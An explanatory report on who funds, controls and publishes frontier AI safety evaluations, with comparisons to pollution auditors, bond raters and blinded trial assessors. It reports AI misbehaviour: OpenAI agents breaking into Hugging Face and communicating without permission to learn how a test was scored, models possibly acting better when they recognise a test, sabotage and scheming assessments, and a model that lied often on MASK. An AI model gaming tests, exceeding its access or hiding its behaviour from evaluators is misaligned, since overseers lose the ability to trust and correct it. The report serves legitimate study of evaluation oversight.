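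| | OpenAI's outside assessors | METR's 2026 pilot | Researchers without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of evaluator** | OpenAI invites them | Companies agree to take part and may leave | Researchers choose themselves |
| **Payment** | OpenAI offers it, and some decline | Donors, plus free model access from companies | Researchers' own funders |
| **What they test** | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | The most capable internal models | Products already released |
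| **Publication** | Needs OpenAI's approval | METR decides, but companies can redact their own information | Researchers decide |

None of these arrangements gives the evaluator a say over release.

### Counting the evaluations in system cards

In 2026, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the evaluations in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations it could map, developers ran 68% themselves and outsiders ran about 166, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate their models. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies much of the money, a concentration significantly greater than chance would produce.

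Evaluators who depend on the same few funders could all lose their funding at once, and they may share blind spots. A shared funder doesn't make them biased towards a developer, though. Many donors to AI safety worry about the technology and may, if anything, prefer alarming results.

The 68% figure gives every evaluation equal weight. A week of expert attacks on a model's safeguards and an automated quiz might each count as one. It also covers only what companies, evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss an outside test that a developer left out of its card. The figure doesn't measure whether internal results were accurate or whether companies chose lenient outside evaluators. A company could run 90% of its tests itself and report every one accurately.

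A long list of tests does not establish that a model is safe. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their test results, which often look strong, still indicate an acceptable level of danger. This criticism also applies to an outside evaluator's score if the developer alone decides what it means.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

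*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several of the criteria concern outside checks. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rerun tests of dangerous capabilities | 50% | 25% | 50% (Anthropic) |
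| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are good enough | 10% | 25% | 25% (OpenAI, G42) |
| Outsiders rerun stress tests of safeguards | 50% | 25% | 50% (Anthropic) |
| Independent internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 90% (G42) |
| Outside evaluators can report without interference | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A score of 50% means the framework covers a point moderately well but with important gaps. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit because it committed to outside reviews about once a year, but those reviews cover whether staff followed the procedures, not whether the model was safe. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored highest because it promised annual external audits. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped to write G42's framework, so it was partly grading its own work. It discloses this and publishes its reasons for every score.

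The scores measure written promises, and practice can be better or worse. All four companies in METR's pilot scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside findings, yet they let METR publish its report without needing their approval. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Companies have also changed their promises since the scoring, which used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy.

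The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader assessment, gives OpenAI more credit for outside testing. It ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because of the company's "diverse engagement with external testing". Anthropic ranks first overall and in the other five areas.

### Reporting on social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison of what developers and outsiders publish, covers a different set of risks: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders.

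Researchers scored how much detail each report gave on a subject, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. In a sample of providers' release reports, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

The gap is partly due to the different scope of the two groups' reports. Reuel and colleagues found outside papers by searching for studies of each subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias will describe its tests of bias in detail. A developer's release report has to cover every subject and gets a zero for each one it omits. The scores also measure how fully a test was reported, not how good it was, so a developer could run an excellent evaluation, publish one sentence about it and score 1.

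Changes within a single company are more informative. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although earlier reports had shown it was feasible. One of ten developer representatives interviewed said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. Ten interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but they are direct evidence that a company's interests can determine what it publishes.

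Outsiders can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. Only about 8% of developers' release reports included anything about the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders published almost nothing on the subject because they rarely have the facts. They also lack the facts about energy use when a developer won't disclose where or how long it trained a model. Some of the study's authors disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations it covered.

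### Whether companies act on outside findings

Outside testing can reduce risk only if somebody acts on the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on such results. They gathered 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

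The researchers classed a minority of these, 211, as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

| Stage | Findings |
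|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Specific public response from the company | 25 |
| No specific public response | 154 |

A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Under this demanding standard, a company would count as not responding if it fixed a problem before launch without mentioning who had found it, had already found the same flaw itself, or kept quiet about a repair because the details could help attackers. The same would apply to a company that investigated a finding and reasonably concluded that it was mistaken.

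The share of significant findings that companies ignored could therefore be anywhere from zero to 86%. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, for example, they would have ignored 43% of the 179. Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can verify. An unannounced repair does little to help someone decide whether to trust a model, because they cannot tell that it happened.

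The 1,120 may also leave out warnings that companies kept private, because evaluators can publish some findings only with the developer's approval. That would make the public record look less alarming than the full one. Problems that a company fixed so promptly that no one wrote about them may be missing too, which would make companies look less responsive than they are.

Governments did not respond much more visibly. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), with binding action in only one case. They compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues in favour of wider access, so his position on outside evaluation was public before this study appeared.

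Companies can meet the standard when they choose to. OpenAI published a list of which gpt-oss recommendations it adopted, with its reasons for rejecting the others. This is close to what the researchers were looking for, although the list concerned a test's method rather than a dangerous result.

### Researchers without an agreement

*FLARE-AI* (2026) uses "third party" only for evaluators who have no contract with the developer, and calls contracted evaluators "second parties". By that definition, much of the outside testing reported in system cards is second-party work. Unaffiliated researchers can publish without any company's approval, respond quickly to new problems and bring expertise that a developer may not have thought to hire.

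Outside researchers' main legal problem is that testing a model's safeguards can look like misuse. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tries to make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon may lose their account or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbor, meaning a promise not to sue over good-faith safety research, and a technical one, meaning protection against account suspension. Reuel and colleagues suggest a similar protection for companies that report unfavourable results in good faith.

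Even with a safe harbor, a developer could still exclude a researcher whose findings it dislikes if the developer decides what counts as good faith. Legal protection also does not give researchers access to a model before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that researchers who test only the public product face limits on how many requests they can send, and that the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do.

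These barriers are lower for models that anyone can download and run, because evaluators don't need an account that the developer could suspend. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 in partnership with the developer and three without any company involvement. Those three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their models' weights.

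## Cases where insiders and outsiders judged the same AI model

System cards show who ran each test, but they seldom report both the company's and an outsider's results for the same model on the same question. In a few cases, a company and an outsider have both published such results. Most of these cases became well known because the results differed. Matching results rarely make news, so these cases show how differences arise but not how often they occur.

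### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer said on a livestream that its new model, o3, could solve more than 25% of them, when no competing model solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% in Epoch's own test, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

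| | OpenAI's test | Epoch's test |
|---|---|---|
| **Score** | Over 25% | About 10% |
| **Model** | Prerelease version | Version on public release |
| **Computing power per answer** | "Aggressive" settings | Probably less |
| **Problems** | 180 | 290 |

Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had no part in OpenAI's test. It suggests the gap in results may have arisen because OpenAI used a better harness, allowed the model more computing power, or used a different set of problems.

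The choice of problems probably can't explain the gap alone. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and failed the rest would have scored 16%. The change of model probably mattered more. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the prerelease version, said that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

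The results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, but its executive promoted a higher score from a version that customers never got. Differences in settings and effort probably produced most of the gap, and OpenAI's commercial interest may explain why it advertised the higher score.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known who was paying.

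This arrangement gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two scores well. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, o3's score in Epoch's test would probably have risen too, because OpenAI also owned the problems in that test. Epoch had kept the right to publish its own evaluations, and it used that right to report a lower score for its funder's best-known model.

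Epoch's lower score for o3 was not necessarily the more accurate one. In November 2025, Epoch let models process ten times as much text per problem, because they were increasingly reaching the limit. An audit then found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the new version, although the rankings stayed similar. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was solving 87% of the main set.

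### Private testing on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into scores. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, ignoring ties.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had ten private versions on the site between January and March 2025. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release. The winning score probably included some luck, as in the earlier example of picking the best of several sepsis models.

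The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena answers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

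The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Luck alone would then be expected to raise the top score by about 6 points if a developer tested two equally good versions, and by about 21 points if it tested 27. A model with a 21-point lead would win only about 53% of votes, but that can be enough to move it several places up a crowded ranking.

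The two sides give very different estimates of how much testing several versions raises a model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues say in one place that testing ten versions adds about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

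Part of this disagreement is about what counts as inflation. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. The second may really have been better, and if so, choosing it would help users as well as the company. LMArena makes this argument, and says it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address companies' ability to quietly drop the lower scores.

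New votes correct an inflated score only if they are for the model that customers get. In April 2025, Meta admitted that it had promoted benchmark scores for a different version from the one it had released to developers, according to BusinessGhana.

LMArena says its policy on prerelease testing had been public since March 2024 and that the testing was open to every developer. It promised to make the policy clearer. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This should reduce the effect of lucky early scores, though developers can still benefit from a provisional first place on launch day.

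Selection explains this case better than settings or effort, and the leaderboard's rules allowed it. The study can't show how much Meta gained, because the researchers did not have the private versions' final scores. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. LMArena was defending its own product, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers began the study after noticing that users saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They disclose this and their ties to Cohere in the paper.

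### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Each relaxed some of its own safeguards so that they would not interfere with the tests. Neither company controlled the tests of its own models, but the evaluator was a competitor that might benefit from bad results.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

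OpenAI (2025) wrote that Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, matched its own internal findings, and that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified. OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave mixed results.

| OpenAI's test | Result for the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores, the same as o3 |
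| Obeying the operator's instructions when a user's conflict with them | Slightly better than o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safeguards | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without making things up | Refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
| Avoiding scheming, meaning deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal | Sonnet 4 was among the best, but Opus 4 did poorly with reasoning switched on |

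Some of these differences came from the tests. OpenAI's staff had written the conflicting instructions to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, then replayed the same conversations to Claude. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably favoured Claude. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI's automated grader made errors, and Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI took them into account. OpenAI could have made its rival look worse by ignoring those errors.

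The ranking on the factual test also depends on the measure used. Counting false statements would favor Claude, while counting useful answers might favor o3.

The exercise is evidence that competitors can report favourable findings about each other, but weaker evidence that they would do so when more was at stake. Both companies had a reason to be polite, because each knew the other was about to publish results about its models. The tests also covered models already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out.

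### Outside reviews of safety claims

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR assesses Anthropic's argument rather than producing its own score. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, which had seen redacted and unredacted drafts.

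Anthropic later wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

METR was more critical two months later. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. In its updated review, METR noted that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys like Anthropic's. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

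METR objected to Anthropic's argument, but the risk could still be very low. The disagreement therefore came mainly from method and effort, since better evidence might have supported the same conclusion. Anthropic's interest may have made it easier for the company to accept a weak argument for a reassuring answer, but the company also gave METR the non-public material it needed to criticise that argument. METR updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

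Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes a 2026 government test of four Claude models, one of them unreleased. The researchers warned that the models might recognise a test and behave better during it, which would make sabotage look rarer than it is. They also used Petri, a testing tool developed by Anthropic. Using the company's tool makes their results easier to compare with Anthropic's, but both sides could then miss the same problem.

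| Question | Company's or operator's result | Outsiders' result | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3's score on FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | Settings, effort and a different version |
| Gain from private testing on Chatbot Arena | 11 points after 50 tests | About 50 points after 20, in a simulation | Assumptions about how much versions differ |
| Alignment of o3 | Robust in internal tests | As good as Anthropic's own models or better | No clear difference |
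| Presentation of evidence on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Published as adequate | Generally clear, with some gaps | Small differences over analysis |
| Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low | Not adequately supported | Method and effort |

Only the FrontierMath row compares a developer's score with an outsider's on the same scale. The safety findings in the other rows are judgements, which are harder to compare but often matter more to release decisions.

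### Disputes over safety frameworks

Sometimes both sides accept the test result but disagree about what the company's own rules require. The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, alleges several breaches of safety frameworks. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

- OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in cybersecurity in February 2026. The Midas Project says this should have triggered safeguards against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.
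- Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then that it had run additional ones and found the model safe to launch.
- xAI's framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

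The xAI case is the clearest because the framework set a numerical limit and the model exceeded it. The other two depend more on how one interprets the company's promises, and Google may have run adequate tests without publishing them. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter oversight, so it also has an interest in how these cases are judged. But in each case, the company that wanted to release the model also interpreted the rule, and no independent body could settle the dispute before launch.

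Holden Karnofsky, who helped to write Anthropic's original safety policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account is unusually good evidence that people inside the company felt the conflict of interest, though not that it changed a result.

A GovAI researcher quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) said that companies often run models internally with key safeguards switched off, so evaluations published before a release may not represent how staff have used the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off during tests in which their models broke into other companies' systems.

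### What METR could see at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the platform of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and the two agreed terms on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. It agreed to seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the other. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, later damage to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its response.

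According to The Decoder, METR had recently described the access that a thorough investigation would need. Its access at OpenAI fell short of that description in three respects and met it only in the interviews with staff.

| Access METR recommends | Access it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | It could not run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
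| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, including the models' raw reasoning and covering a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they used |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data | How training had produced the behaviour was out of scope |

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of that selection. In response, OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total, and provided a much larger set chosen by a simpler rule, which suggests that it wanted more than a quick endorsement.

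METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the team relied heavily on AI agents running an OpenAI model. The agents made errors that the team took some time to notice, and METR expects that it missed others.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to publish 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and acknowledged that it had been aware of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

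Despite these limits, the public got a second account based on the original records. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI published its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen that report in advance and did not check its claims, although OpenAI had drawn partly on METR's work.

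According to Gioino, OpenAI's report showed that the company's own monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The difference between the two reports is therefore not simply that the insider's was flattering and the outsider's was critical.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Internal evaluators depend on their employer for both their jobs and their access to models. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Kelvin Chan, Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

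OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain publicly what they had done.

The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but was given no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

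The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it can't describe without revealing more confidential information, and the researchers may have done what they thought their jobs required. Approval to talk to METR would not necessarily cover every document or detail, so Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be partly true.

As Chan reports the two accounts, neither involves a test result that OpenAI changed or suppressed, so the case is poor evidence that the company's evaluations are biased. It is better evidence of OpenAI's power over its evaluators, since the company decides what counts as sensitive, investigates suspected breaches and dismisses the employee, and need not publish its reasons.

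The researchers said that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Even a justified dismissal could have that effect if other employees don't know what is allowed. This would also matter to outside evaluators, who may not know what to ask for without employees' help. In August, METR had relied on OpenAI researchers who were willing to answer questions and explain how they had assembled the data.

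That summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Specialist teams may evaluate models better than a central one, but evaluators who work inside the teams whose models they assess may find it harder to report a result that delays a colleague's launch.

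## Experiments on separating the evaluator from the evaluated

The AI cases described so far cannot show how a different arrangement would have changed the results, because nobody ran the same evaluation twice, changing only who paid the evaluator or what instructions it received. Researchers have run similar comparisons in pollution control, finance and medicine. No such experiment appears to have been published for AI safety evaluations, so the evidence from other fields applies only by analogy. That evidence is also much stronger for some of the five powers a developer can hold than for others.

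### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

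The original scheme already required auditors to have qualified staff and to get a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for false reporting. They could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A factory could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

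The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly put about half of 473 factories into a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Factories in the old scheme reported paying an average of 24,000.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
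- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories stayed in the old scheme. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of these factories, without warning their auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

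### The fall in false reports

The percentages below follow from the study's regression estimates.

| | Old scheme | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. For airborne dust, auditors in the reformed scheme still reported 39% of readings as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 73% in the old scheme. The re-checks found only 14% of readings in that range.

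Auditors in the old scheme also reported fewer very low dust readings than the re-checks found, even though a low reading would have pleased the factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample. Some of the error may therefore have come from low fees and skipped work, not only from a wish to keep the client happy.

Some auditing firms worked in both schemes at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. An AI company that hires a reputable evaluator may likewise get a biased evaluation if the terms of the work reward bias.

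The experiment has some weaknesses. About 30% of the factories filed no report, and adjusting for how they differed from the rest reduces the fall in false reports from 23 to 19 percentage points. The re-checked factories in the old scheme were not a random sample, because the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked in the reformed scheme. The researchers had also designed the reform they were judging, although the colleges took the measurements.

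### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories from both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed scheme. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely high readings in the old scheme account for part of the difference in averages, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations.

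The way the regulator punished violations explains why only the worst polluters cleaned up. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's electricity. That share was below 10% when pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Factories apparently responded to accurate reports only when they expected a serious penalty. More accurate evaluations of AI models might similarly have little effect on safety if nobody can act on a bad result.

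Duflo and colleagues estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every factory in the reformed scheme got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much any one change contributed. There were too few factories to test each change separately.

The changes probably depended on one another. If a central fund had paid the auditors but factories had still chosen them, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old fee, many auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements. Higher fees without re-checks would have given dishonest auditors more money for the same false reports.

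The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed scheme relative to the old one. Nothing else in the scheme changed then, but the researchers had not randomised the timing, and the estimate depends on their assumptions about underlying trends. They also found tentative signs that a recent re-check made auditors more accurate at factories in the old scheme, perhaps because auditors realised somebody might check those reports too.

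The old scheme's three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for one factory was not enough to prevent false reports, since 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant. The limit may have helped a little, but no factories operated without it, so there is no comparison to show how much. Openness about the conflict of interest wasn't enough either. Everybody knew that factories paid their auditors, so the regulator was sceptical of the reports and gave them little more than a formal review. This kept it from believing false figures, but it still didn't have accurate ones.

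### Changing who pays: bond ratings

A bond rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. US rating agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, only Moody's, of the two, depended on fees from the companies it rated.

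Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category and estimate that it saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

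S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change of outlook at S&P would not easily explain that pattern. The comparison with Moody's also controls for anything that affected both agencies equally, such as the state of the economy. But S&P chose when to switch, so this was not a randomized experiment, and something else at S&P may have changed at about the same time.

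A higher rating could also be more accurate. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a company should share more private information with a rating agency it has a contract with. The study found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. On this reading, S&P had been too harsh when it had less information. Outside evaluators of AI face the same trade-off between independence and access.

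Later evidence does not settle whether ratings are better when issuers or investors pay for them. Research summarised by the journal Review of Finance found that agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to whichever kind of debt earned them the most. In 2005 that was structured finance, which bundles many loans into one security and brought in 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds. But *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, by Qin and Zhou, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found that neither model was consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

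Investors have preferences too, since those who already own a bond lose money if its rating falls. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), people acting as raters shifted their ratings to suit the positions of their investor clients. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A fund for AI evaluations could have the same weakness if its donors strongly wanted reassuring or alarming results.

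Separating evaluators from the business side inside a company may also help. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's finding that, within one rating agency, the team that monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them.

### Hiding who is being judged: blinded assessors

Blinded assessors in a clinical trial don't know which patients received the new treatment, so their hopes for it cannot influence their decisions about who got better.

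Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's chest pain was. For each trial, they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessments by the one from the blinded assessments. A ratio below 1 means the treatment looked better to assessors who knew who had received it. The average ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

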